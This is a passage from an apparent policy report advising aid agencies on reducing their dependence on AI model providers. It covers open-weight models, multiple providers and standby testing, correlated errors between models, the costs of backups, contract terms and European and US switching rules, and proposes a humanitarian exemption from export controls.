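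An agency can avoid most of the trouble by matching the model to the task. A Chinese model may be good at sorting Somali complaints about broken water pumps. A unit that researches asylum claims by Uyghurs should use a different model, because a plausible answer that leaves something out could help send someone back to prison.

The law may also narrow the choice of model. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and other governments have similar rules. These rules apply to officials, not charities, but a donor could easily write one into a grant. Since 2020 the United States has barred recipients of federal grants from spending the money on telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. If it extended that rule to Chinese AI models, an agency that depended on Kimi or DeepSeek would have to replace it or give up the grant. Mistral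 Large 4 and Apertus carry less of this risk.

### If the makers stop releasing weights

No company has promised to keep publishing its best models. Alibaba released many open models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025, for paying customers. Interconnects expected Chinese developers of open models to run short of money first, possibly before the end of 2026, and the effects on their models to show three to nine months later. Amazon and Mistral have since released large open-weight models, so the supply depends less on China. But both companies publish weights for commercial reasons, such as attracting customers to their clouds, and could stop.

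If every developer stopped releasing open-weight models tomorrow, existing copies would keep working. Their knowledge would become outdated, and a four-month lag behind hosted models would grow to sixteen months after a year. At first, this would hardly matter for translating complaints or sorting reports. But attackers would keep improving, and so would the hosted tools that other agencies used, so staff would gradually return to those tools. An agency can slow this by updating the documents its model searches, so the model can answer questions about a new crisis without retraining.

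## Using several providers

An institution that can't run a strong enough model itself can still avoid relying on one company. Opening an account with a second hosted provider takes an afternoon and usually costs nothing until staff use it. But the account alone isn't a usable backup, and some events would cut off access to both providers on the same day.

### Four ways to spread the risk

The cheapest way to use several providers is to split the work between them, for example by translating complaints with one company's model and drafting reports with another's. The agency pays for each task only once, so the extra costs are a second contract, a second data protection review and training staff on a second product. If one provider disappears, its tasks have no backup, though the other provider's tasks can continue.

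A tested standby is a second model that staff have already approved, connected and tried on real examples of a task. The agency pays little for the model itself, because it sends only test questions. The main cost is staff time, since somebody has to repeat the tests whenever the task or either model changes.

A routing layer, or router, is a program that sits between the agency's software and the providers and switches models automatically. It has an account at each provider and a ranked list of models. It puts each request into the format that the top model requires, and if it receives an error, or nothing within, say, twenty seconds, it tries the next model on the list. It can't detect a fluent mistranslation. An engineer has to maintain the router, and staff have to test the prompts on every model in the list. The router should also record which model gave each answer, or a weaker model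 could translate complaints for a week without anyone noticing.

Some routers reach the same model by two routes, such as Claude from Anthropic directly and Claude through Amazon's cloud. This helps if one route has an outage, but in June 2026 Fable 5 disappeared from both.

With a manual fallback, people do the task without a model, which is slow but still works if every provider is gone. The agency needs a list of interpreters, a simple form and a rule about which cases to handle first. It can pay an interpreter by the hour if it receives 20 complaints a day, but not if it receives 1,000. Staff also have to practise because their skills may fade, as seems to have happened to the Polish doctors who used AI in colonoscopies.

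### The chance of losing everything

Engineers call an event that takes out several suppliers at once a common-cause failure. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each year a provider has a 5% chance of failing an agency for reasons of its own, such as a commercial dispute. Suppose also that each year there is a 4% chance of a government order that stops all the providers in one country from serving the agency. An agency with one provider keeps it only if neither happens, so it loses that provider in 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8% of years.

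If the agency has two providers in the same country, it loses both when the order comes, or when there is no order but each fails separately:

0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 4.2%.

If the two providers are in different countries and their risks are unrelated, the agency loses both in about 0.8% of years (0.088 × 0.088).

| Providers | Agency loses at least one | Agency loses all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 8.8% | 8.8% |
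| Two in the same country | 13.4% | 4.2% |
| Three in the same country | 17.7% | 4.0% |
| Two in different countries | 16.8% | 0.8% |

A third provider in the same country barely helps, because the order accounts for almost all the remaining risk. Each extra provider also makes it more likely that something will go wrong. If the fictional agency splits its 40 tasks evenly between two providers with no standby, it loses about 3.5 tasks a year on average, the same as with one provider. The losses are smaller but happen more often.

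The table counts years in which the agency loses both providers, even if it loses one in March and the other in October. Two unrelated interruptions of 18 days each would overlap only about one time in ten. If both providers are in the same country, an order would remove them on the same day, so using a second country helps more than the table suggests. However, the two countries' risks are rarely completely unrelated. A 1% chance of an event that hits both providers would raise the 0.8% to 1.8%.

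No government has yet ordered all its AI companies to stop serving a customer, so nobody can estimate the 4% from past cases. It is probably too high for a small British charity and may be too low for the International Criminal Court.

### What competing providers share

Providers in the same country are subject to the same government, which could cut off all of them. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected customers to conclude that future models from OpenAI and Google could also be cut off. Anthropic had defended itself in June by pointing out that other companies' models could find the same software flaws. A government that accepted this but still feared the technique would have a reason to suspend all of those models.

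Providers and the tools built on them also share clouds and networks. VentureBeat's *Cloud collapse* reports that a fault in Google Cloud's identity system took the programming tools Replit and LlamaIndex offline in June 2025. OpenAI had just agreed to use the same cloud, although it competes with Google. On 18 November 2025 a failure at Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and reportedly Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) puts the downtime at about five and a half hours. An agency with accounts at both OpenAI and Anthropic could have lost access to both, although neither company's models had failed.

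On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down for part of the same morning. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compares the companies' incident records. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, shortly after 9:25 am on the US east coast, and OpenAI reported problems at 10:43. All three had problems at once for 93 minutes, and all were working again by 1:07 pm. Some Gemini users also complained of failed or slow answers, but Google had not confirmed a widespread fault. Duke University's public incident log for its AI services, *AI* (2026), shows that its help desk reported the OpenAI outage and then added Claude.

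Claude and Grok may have failed together because they share a data centre. SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. It is one of SpaceXAI's compute partners and, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, agreed in May to use all the computing capacity of a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Neither company has publicly connected the two outages.

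OpenAI attributed its own failure to a routing error. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports another theory from users on X, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The 78-minute delay fits that theory, but there is no proof of it. The risk of such an overload exists either way, because thousands of organisations rely on the same few companies as backups and would all turn to them at once.

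The Memphis arrangement also gives one provider's owner influence over another provider. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that his company could take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. An agency that uses Claude with Grok as its standby therefore has two suppliers that are not fully independent of each other.

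The router is another shared point of failure. If a single company hosts it, an outage at that company or a government order to stop service would cut the agency off from every model on the list. The router also stores the keys to all the agency's accounts, so a thief who breaks in gets them all. A cheap precaution is to keep a direct connection to one provider.

An outage of a few hours is harmless for a task that can wait a day, such as the complaint translation in the earlier example. It matters when refugees consult a chatbot at night or a clinic uses a model to interpret for patients. In those cases, a small model on a local computer may be a better backup than another large American service.

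### Why an unused standby fails

A standby model can stop working without anyone noticing. The provider may retire it, or the only employee with the password may leave. Staff may repeatedly improve the main model's prompt without making the same changes to the standby's. Providers also tend to put low limits on accounts that have spent little, so an account that handled ten test questions a month may not be able to process a thousand real complaints in a morning.

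Ticong recommends that organisations temporarily remove their main model from a task and see whether employees can finish the work without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. A failed attempt can reveal missing permissions, incompatible software or untrained staff. The organisation can then fix these problems before an outage.

Suppose the agency's standby is a provider in another country, but nobody has tested it and it has only a 50% chance of working when needed. Using the earlier numbers, the agency then loses both providers in 0.088 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.088) = 4.8% of years, compared with 4.2% for a well-tested standby in the same country. Choosing a provider in another country therefore helps only if staff also keep the connection working.

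### Do different models make different mistakes?

An agency might also use a second model to check the first one's work. Similar behavior is useful in a standby model, because the prompts carry over and staff notice little difference. But it makes the second model a worse checker, because it will approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models also made similar errors when their companies and designs differed. An agency that chooses the two best models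 on the market may therefore get two that fail on the same complaints.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. If three forecasters have equally large errors with that correlation, averaging them leaves

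(1 + 2 × 0.77) / 3 = 85%

of the variance, a measure of how widely errors scatter. With three independent forecasters, 33% would remain. By this measure three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

That probably overstates how alike the models are. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The models tested are also old. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on how researchers define independence and on which models and questions they include. The 33% baseline in the multiple-choice study, for example, assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting, but one usually tempts most people.

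Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models the same 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much pairs of answers had in common by compressing them together, since texts that share patterns make a smaller file together than separately. After adjusting for the answers' length and mix of characters, they found that pairs of models whose answers shared fewer patterns gave the same wrong answer less often on ten other tests. A majority vote of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than a vote of five similarly capable models. Differences in the answers' meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes once the researchers accounted for these patterns.

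So the number of companies is a poor measure of how well models can check each other. A reduction of one in ten is useful for sorting thousands of reports, but it wouldn't replace the Arabic speaker who reads a sample of translations each week. Agreement between five agencies is also weaker evidence than it looks, even if each drafted its report with a different company's model.

If one model wrongly rejects someone, other models may also reject them. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But if several aid agencies ranked families with different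 models, the same families could end up at the bottom of every list.

### What a standby costs the agency

The fictional agency decides that eight of its 40 tasks are critical. If it loses its provider and has prepared nothing, four people need six working days to move all eight, at three person-days each. To keep standbys ready, one person spends a day a month on each critical task, running examples through the second model, updating the prompt and checking the account. That takes 8 × 12 = 96 person-days a year, nearly half of one employee's time, and cuts the stoppage from six days to one.

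If the yearly risk of losing the provider is 10%, the standbys save five days about once in ten years, or half a day a year on average. In staff time, they pay only if a day's stoppage costs more than

96 / (0.10 × 5) = 192 person-days.

To justify the standbys, a one-day stoppage of the eight tasks would have to waste 192 person-days, or $57,600 at the earlier rate of $300 a day. That would mean leaving about 190 people with nothing to do. The true threshold is about 274 person-days, because without standbys the team would finish four of the tasks on day three and the other four on day six. Testing every three months would take only 32 person-days a year and reduce the simpler threshold from 192 to 64, but more of the standbys would have stopped working between tests.

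On these figures, few agencies should keep standbys for all eight tasks. But the calculation counts only the agency's own time, not the harm to people who reported violence if nobody reads their complaints for a week. Managers can instead ask how much they would pay to avoid a day's stoppage. A standby for translation alone costs 12 person-days, or $3,600, a year. If it cuts that task's stoppage from three days to one, the agency pays about $18,000 for each day avoided. Many would consider that reasonable for reports of violence and excessive for drafting newsletters.

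The calculation also leaves out benefits that don't depend on a crisis. Providers eventually retire every hosted model, so the agency will have to do much of this testing anyway. Monthly comparisons may also show that the second model is better or cheaper.

### The Pentagon's eight suppliers

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon made it policy to use several AI providers. In May 2026 Emil Michael said that "never again" would the department be "single-threaded with any one model", according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). He explained that connecting a model to classified systems takes so much work that he couldn't just turn on a few others. The Pentagon had the money for a standby model but had not done the work of connecting one in advance.

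The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the War Department, has announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. This gives it fewer than eight independent model providers, because Oracle mainly provides computing power and hosts other companies' models, OpenAI rents capacity from several of the others, and most of the eight buy Nvidia's chips.

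Rand Waldron, an Oracle vice president, told a sister publication of Defense One that officials wanted to replace Anthropic "with four model providers". He expected different models to suit programming, data analysis, supply chains and targeting, and said that officials were asking cloud companies to make their services easy to connect. Oracle sells such connections, so Waldron had a reason to stress them. The arrangement he described mainly splits work among models, and neither he nor Michael said whether each task has a tested second model.

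The policy improved the Pentagon's bargaining position. Michael said the new suppliers had promised to allow their tools "for all lawful use cases", the wording Anthropic had refused. A buyer with several willing suppliers can turn down one company's conditions, including those that protect the public. Aid agencies spend far too little to gain the same bargaining power.

All eight companies are American. That hardly matters to the Pentagon, because an export order or a sanction would come from its own government. A War Department official quoted by Vincent praised the variety available "across the resilient American technology stack". A European ministry that used the same eight suppliers would still be exposed to a single order from Washington.

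### How companies reacted to the June suspension

European companies were already using several providers when Washington suspended Anthropic's newest models. Ten days after the order, Marchandon's *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reported what executives had told Reuters at a Paris technology conference the week before. Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron and other American and European models. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, though it doesn't yet use DeepSeek in a meaningful way. The French data company ChapsVision uses Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen, and defines sovereignty as having a credible alternative ready if somebody cuts off a key service.

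Cedrik Neike of Siemens said that people often confuse sovereignty with self-sufficiency, which he called "absolutely not the way to do it". The companies are describing something close to operational independence, but naming the models they use doesn't show that they have it. None of them told Reuters how long it would take to move a particular task to another provider.

Advisers disagreed about the lesson. *Total Recall*, by the technology research firm Forrester, called single sourcing the issue, "not US government oversight", which implies that a second American provider would be enough. But Forrester also recommended exploring providers in other regions and running models locally, which makes sense mainly if the government is part of the problem. Gartner, a competing firm, told companies to be deliberate about which countries they depend on. On 21 June, *Do Not Single-Source Your AI*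 (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied, cited a prediction market that gave a 57% chance of the models returning by 1 July. An organisation deciding that day whether to start moving its work had little indication of whether they would be back by then.

Survey data show that using several providers is common and was growing before June. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In January, 81% were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Their main reason for using several was performance. Companies favoured OpenAI for general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic for programming and data analysis. The sample was not random, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested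 in OpenAI.

The best figures for June come from Okta, whose software logs employees in to their applications at more than 20,000 organisations. The share of organisations using only one AI provider fell by 1.2 percentage points between May and June 2026. Okta attributes the fall to companies expanding their range of tools and doesn't mention the suspension. One month's change can't show whether the order had an effect. Okta also counts Microsoft 365 as an AI platform, so a company with ordinary office software that adds ChatGPT counts as having two providers.

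Neither survey asked whether companies had tested a backup. A company that writes code with Claude and answers customers with ChatGPT counts as diversified in Okta's data, yet it could lose either service and have no replacement.

### Did more donors bring more freedom?

Aid agencies have long tried to reduce their dependence on any one donor by taking money from several, and their experience suggests that the kind of donor matters more than the number. Judging by the UN refugee agency's 2025 accounts, an agency that replaced American money with the European Union's would have had less freedom to reallocate it, while adding a donor like Sweden would have given the agency more freedom. Those accounts cover one agency for one year, so they don't show how adding donors affects an agency over time.

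More donors also mean more reports, audits and contracts. In the Grand Bargain, donors promised to simplify and harmonise their reporting requirements, partly because aid agencies were writing separate accounts of the same work for each donor. Similarly, an agency that adds a second AI provider must read a second usage policy and complete a second data protection review.

The combined effect of donors' conditions depends on what each condition covers. An earmark restricts only the donor's own money, so a charity with one donor for Sudan and another for Yemen can work in both countries. The American rules of 2026 on abortion and gender apply to everything a foreign charity does abroad, including work that Sweden pays for. A charity with ten donors that each set rules this broad could do only what all ten allowed.

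Using several providers can increase or reduce the number of places an agency can serve, because each provider has its own list of supported countries. Of the ten conflict-affected or sanctioned places compared earlier, eight were served by at least one of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the spring and early summer of 2026, but only Palestine and Ukraine were served by all three. An agency that chooses a provider for each office could work in eight of the places. If its router may send any request to any of the three companies, their terms would allow it to serve only two. The router therefore has to check where the user is, and which companies allow use there, before it sends a request.

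Donors also have common causes of failure. Several of the largest governments cut aid in the same year, so an agency with a dozen government donors could still lose money from several at once. Finding another government donor seldom removes the duty to screen partners, because UN resolutions on terrorism bind every government. Similarly, all three large American providers forbid support for terrorism, and an agency that objects to one provider's wording will find similar wording at the others.

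Médecins Sans Frontières owes its independence to millions of individual supporters, none of whom gives enough to set terms. An agency can't copy that with AI, because only a handful of companies train the strongest models. It can make each of those companies replaceable, which protects it from one company's decision but not from rules the companies share.

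## Contract terms and legal protections

A contract can restrain a provider that an agency isn't yet ready to leave. Eight kinds of clause would help an aid agency most, and the table shows how far two large providers grant them. The Anthropic entries follow its standard business terms in force in late November 2026. The OpenAI entries draw on both its May 2025 services agreement, which it replaced in January 2026, and its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated in November.

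| Clause | Provider's power that it limits | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before suspension | cutting off access | "reasonable efforts" to notify, no minimum period | the same, unless it has to act at once |
| Guaranteed life of a model version | retiring or replacing a model | no | no, but customers may leave after a serious downgrade |
| No one-sided change of terms | rewriting the conditions | no, 30 days' notice | no, and the online service terms override the contract |
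| Data return and deletion | keeping or withholding data | deletion on request | deletion within 30 days of the contract's end |
| Audit | keeping its workings private | security reports only | security reports, once a year |
| Exit help | leaving the customer to move alone | no | no |
| Escrow of weights | withholding the model for good | no | no |
| Choice of law | deciding where and how to settle disputes | Irish or Californian law, arbitration | arbitration |

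### What the standard contracts grant

Anthropic promises to restore a suspended service as soon as it reasonably can, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension. OpenAI's agreement gave more protection to an agency with a public chatbot. If one visitor broke the rules, OpenAI could ask the agency to block that visitor, and could act itself if the agency didn't.

Anthropic can also end the whole contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. Under its 2025 agreement, OpenAI could do so only in a few cases, such as a serious breach, insolvency or a copyright claim it couldn't resolve. In the earlier examples, 30 days is enough to move complaint translation but not payroll, which takes 90 days to move and can be down for at most ten. The agency that runs payroll therefore needs to negotiate at least 80 days' notice.

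Large buyers such as UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, add their own conditions to cloud contracts (UNHCR, 2023). UNHCR requires a supplier to give 90 days' written notice if it or a subcontractor is about to cease to exist, for example through a merger or bankruptcy, and to include an exit plan. A bankrupt company may be unable to do this, and the requirement doesn't cover a healthy company that suspends an account.

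Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI guarantees how long a model version will last. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but its commercial terms don't include this, so an agency that relies on the notice should have it written into the contract. OpenAI promised to tell customers about any update that materially reduced what the service could do, and customers then had five business days to decide whether to leave. An agency that tests its AI translator once a month would probably miss that deadline. OpenAI might also not count an update as a reduction if it made the model worse at Tigrinya but better at everything else. UNHCR's conditions, written for ordinary cloud software, require 60 days' notice of planned downtime but no notice of a change in how the software behaves.

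Anthropic and OpenAI can each change their standard terms without customers' agreement. Anthropic offers to email customers when it changes the main documents, and every agency that uses Claude should sign up for these emails. OpenAI's service terms prevail wherever they conflict with a customer's agreement. An agency could therefore negotiate a better clause and lose it when OpenAI later edits a web page, so its lawyer should insist that no online document can override the signed contract.

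Customers can also object when OpenAI brings in a new subcontractor to process their data. Under OpenAI's *Data processing addendum*, if the two sides can't settle the objection within 30 days, either may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds any prepaid fees for the remaining period. Like the clause on downgrades, this gives the customer a right to leave, which is of little use to an agency that can't move its work in time.

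The standard terms protect customers better on data. Under both companies' terms, customers keep the rights to what they type and own the answers, and neither company trains models on business customers' text without permission. Anthropic deletes a customer's content on request, apart from backups and anything the law requires it to keep. OpenAI could keep content that it classed as abusive. Neither contract gives a departing customer a period to retrieve its files.

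UNHCR requires its suppliers to hand over a complete copy of its data in a readable format, help the next supplier take over, and prove in writing that they have removed the data. They must store the data only in countries that recognise the UN's legal immunities. If a government demands the data, they must tell UNHCR as soon as the law allows and try to contest the demand. An ordinary charity has no such immunity, but it can ask its suppliers to accept the same duties to notify it of government demands and try to contest them.

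Audit clauses are harder to use. Both providers offer reports on security, but these won't reveal whether a model plays down one side's account of a siege. McElhinney and colleagues expect agencies to secure a right to audit an AI system, in proportion to its risk, throughout its working life and after the contract ends. A small agency has nobody to do such an audit, and a large provider is unlikely to open its offices to thousands of customers. An agency can learn much of what it needs to know from the monthly test with real examples, which doesn't require the provider's consent.

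A provider's help with switching matters less for a hosted model than for a database, because most of the work is in adapting the agency's own prompts, tests and connections. The most useful help would be a promise to keep the old model running at the same price while staff test the new one.

In software escrow, a long-standing practice, a vendor deposits its source code with a neutral firm, which releases it to customers if the vendor goes out of business. A model provider could deposit a model's weights in the same way, but those weights are its most valuable secret. A customer who received them might need a server costing several hundred thousand dollars to run them, and an export order could forbid the escrow firm from sending them abroad. By contrast, OpenAI's service terms require customers who install its software on their own machines to delete every copy when the contract ends.

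For smaller products, an agency may not need escrow. If a vendor fine-tunes an open model to answer refugees' questions, for example, the agency can ask for a copy of the finished weights at delivery.

The choice of governing law affects the cost of a dispute more than its outcome. Anthropic applies Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain, and California law to everyone else. European customers contract with an Irish company, but that company depends on its American parent for the model.

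Even a customer who wins a dispute recovers little. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months and excludes the cost of buying a substitute. OpenAI's agreement had a similar limit. Suppose the fictional agency with 40 tasks spent $2,000 on its model last year. Changing providers would cost it $36,000, but it could recover at most $2,000. UNHCR's conditions entitle it to a refund for any time the service is down. On the same $2,000 bill, the refund for an 18-day outage would be about $99.

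### What no contract can promise

A contract with a model provider does not bind the provider's government. Anthropic may end its contract immediately if it reasonably concludes that the law forbids it to serve the customer. OpenAI's agreement let it suspend access whenever the law required. Anthropic's terms also have a force majeure clause, which excuses either side from failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control.

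UNHCR requires its suppliers to restore service from another site at their own cost after a disaster, even if the force majeure clause would otherwise excuse them. This protects the agency against a fire or a flood, but a second data centre does not help if the supplier is not allowed to serve the customer at all.

In June 2026, Anthropic's terms let it suspend Fable 5 without owing customers anything, because it was obeying a government order. Even a customer with the strictest contract would have lost the model at the same time.

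HSF Kramer advises businesses to review their vendor contracts and contingency plans in case they suddenly lose a model. A provider can still promise to do anything an order doesn't prohibit, such as telling customers at once which models the order covers, keeping the others running and refunding unused fees. It can also promise to apply for an export licence on a customer's behalf, though neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's standard terms include this. In June, such an application might have brought an agency to the attention of the officials who chose two weeks later which organisations could have Mythos 5.

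### European and American rules on changing supplier

Legislators can give customers rights that customers couldn't negotiate on their own. The European Union's Data Act, most of which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch provider. A provider may require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically impossible, and it must keep the service running during the move. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge only what the move costs it, and from then on it may charge nothing.

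The act probably covers hosted models, because it applies to services that give customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources, including software sold as a service. But the switching rules don't mention AI models, so a provider could dispute this. Anthropic's commercial terms don't contain the 30-day retrieval period, and its index of legal documents lists nothing on switching. The company may think the rules don't apply to Claude, or it may address them in product-specific terms.

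Even if the act applies, it solves only part of the problem. Customers can take away what they put into a service and what came out of it, but not the provider's trade secrets. An agency could therefore leave with its prompts, documents and saved conversations, but probably not with a model fine-tuned on its own examples. The act also doesn't shorten the approval and testing that determine how long leaving takes in the translation example. It is more useful to an agency whose case files sit in one company's cloud. It protects customers in the EU, so an office in Nairobi or Geneva doesn't have these rights. It also doesn't apply when the provider cuts the customer off.

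Another part of the act makes some unfair terms unenforceable if one business imposed them on another without negotiation. It presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the stronger side end a contract at unreasonably short notice. This might not apply to Anthropic's 30-day notice period, because the rule concerns terms about access to data and related duties, and a court might decide that access to a model is something else.

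In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt custom-made services and smaller providers from most of the switching rules if their contracts were signed by the day those rules took effect. A standard service from a large company such as OpenAI or Google would not be exempt.

National authorities enforce the Data Act, and many countries had not yet named theirs when its switching rules began to apply. The big cloud companies acted before any regulator did. On 11 January 2024, the day the act entered into force, Google stopped charging customers for moving all their data elsewhere, and Amazon and Microsoft did the same in March.

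European banks have stronger protection under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025. A bank must have an exit plan for every technology supplier that supports an important function. It must identify alternatives, test the plan and review it regularly. Its contract with the supplier must allow inspections and include a transition period during which the service continues. No other law comes as close to meeting the leaving-time test, though DORA requires an "adequate" transition period without setting a number of days.

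The bank has the duty to plan, so a supervisor can act before any supplier causes trouble. In November 2025 the European financial supervisors also named 19 technology companies as critical and placed them under direct oversight. They include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

DORA doesn't cover aid agencies, but it can help them negotiate. A provider whose model supports an important function at a European bank has to accept these clauses from the bank. The provider's lawyers therefore have the wording ready, and an agency can ask for the same clauses.

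American guidance on buying AI covers only the government's own purchases and gives other customers nothing to enforce. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-22, to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. New contracts should cover matters such as moving data and models to another supplier, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. The memorandum excludes national security systems, so it didn't apply to Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, and replacing it there took about seven months.

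### Can small agencies bargain together?

UNHCR can send a supplier nine pages of its own conditions, while a charity with 30 staff typically accepts the provider's standard terms by clicking "I agree". UNHCR's public template doesn't show which AI companies have accepted its conditions. Some of the template's time limits are in square brackets, which usually means they are negotiable.

Contract guidance for such charities has improved. Coppi (2026), in *Suggested foundations for a digital service framework in the algorithmic age*, presents Access Now's model for buying and managing technology. It recommends that every agreement require the supplier to disclose its use of AI, and specify who owns the data and models and who is liable for AI errors. The customer should also be able to leave safely if the system no longer meets its needs or the supplier radically changes its data policy.

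The framework uses the example of an imaginary charity that gives refugees legal help. A compulsory update makes the charity's data collection software start sending information to the supplier's cloud, and the supplier can't remove the new function. The charity escapes by switching to an alternative that its procurement team had already identified. It adds penalties, termination rights and remedies for the people affected to its contracts only after switching, so these clauses protect it only against later problems.

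The framework divides the work among five departments, from procurement to data protection, but in many local organisations one person does the work of all five. Coppi also doubts that careful procurement can replace regulation while the big technology companies have so much more power than their humanitarian customers, and he cites critics who call regulating AI by contract a "regulatory hallucination".

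Contract terms also can't protect an organisation that never negotiates them. Coppi reports that Ireland's Department of Justice deployed up to three chatbots without a procurement process. One answered asylum seekers, who had little alternative because the department had closed its phone line. Two came out of an innovation scheme that should have led to a proper tender, and the third, Microsoft Copilot, was part of a larger contract for customer service software. Human rights campaigners found that the chatbots gave misleading answers. An aid agency can guard against acquiring AI without negotiation by requiring suppliers to ask before they switch on any new AI feature, but Coppi warns that a customer who refuses an update may lose the whole service.

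*SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, May 2026) adds a check just before a system goes live. Staff confirm that the contract covers data ownership, audits, exit and notice of model changes, and that it reflects what the agency promised the people it serves. If those people can demand changes, the contract should require the supplier to respond. Few other guides connect the contract to the people affected by it. But the framework is voluntary and provides no certification, and its independent audit service is still being planned.

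A shared standard would help agencies most if they used it to buy together. Coppi found that none of the sector's many joint procurement initiatives seemed to focus on digital systems, let alone AI. He asks agencies to share contract terms, resist non-disclosure agreements and develop common tools, and donors to pay for shared access to audited models. Members of NetHope, the technology consortium, have promised in a code of conduct to align how they assess and buy AI, and Coppi wants them to start by collecting good contract clauses.

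The UN has gone furthest with shared hosting. The United Nations International Computing Centre, which runs computer services for UN bodies, has opened an AI Hub that offers these bodies several ways to host models and a place to test them safely. The hub is the nearest thing to a UN-wide arrangement, but it doesn't set common terms with the model companies. It also doesn't directly serve local charities, which have the least bargaining power. They might get access through a larger agency, but Coppi asks who would then be responsible for the security of the charities' data.

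Even a united sector would be a small customer. If a thousand agencies each spent $20,000 a year on one provider's models, the provider would receive $20 million a year, a tenth of the maximum value of OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department. That might be enough to get better data terms, longer notice and a named person to call when an account is suspended, but it wouldn't persuade a company to keep an old model running for years.

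Agencies would have more influence over the companies that host open models. Many hosts offer the same model, and some are small enough to care about a $20 million customer. Agencies buying jointly could require a fixed version, 90 days' notice and help with migration. The host could easily agree because it doesn't own the model and has no successor to promote.

### A humanitarian exemption for AI

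Governments, unlike providers, can promise that their orders will exempt aid work. They did this for aid money, most broadly in Security Council resolution 2664. An equivalent for AI would let providers keep serving recognised aid organisations despite sanctions or export controls. No one seems to have publicly backed the idea. Access Now's recommendations to governments and donors, which appeared three months before the June order, don't include it. University of Surrey researchers proposed guarantees of access between governments, but to protect countries rather than aid agencies.

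Much of the legal basis for exempting aid projects' use of AI from sanctions may already exist. The American humanitarian licences of 2022 allow many transactions that aid projects need, and the Treasury could state that these include access to an AI model. It was similarly specific about software in September 2022, when it widened a licence for internet services in Iran during protests there and named automated translation among the services that American companies could provide. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still leave Iran off their lists of supported countries. Translation is only one use of their models, which may explain part of their caution. The experience of banks suggests that a company's lawyers also need to be convinced that the company won't be punished for relying on an exemption.

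Export controls are more difficult because the aid exemptions don't apply to them, and the Security Council is unlikely to overrule a permanent member's controls on its own technology. The US Commerce Department would have to write the exemption itself. Its second letter to Anthropic in June, which restored chosen organisations' access to Mythos 5, showed that it can. A similar list, drawn up in advance, could cover UN agencies and the charities that take part in UN-coordinated responses.

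The strongest objection is that an exemption for people differs from an exemption for money. Officials feared that foreigners would use Fable 5 to attack computer systems. A hacker who stole an aid agency's password would gain the access that the order was meant to prevent, and the break-in at the International Committee of the Red Cross shows that hackers do target aid organisations. Limiting the exemption to models without dangerous hacking capabilities would meet this objection. Such an exemption would have changed nothing in June, because Anthropic's older models never went offline, but it would matter if a future order covered everything a company sells.

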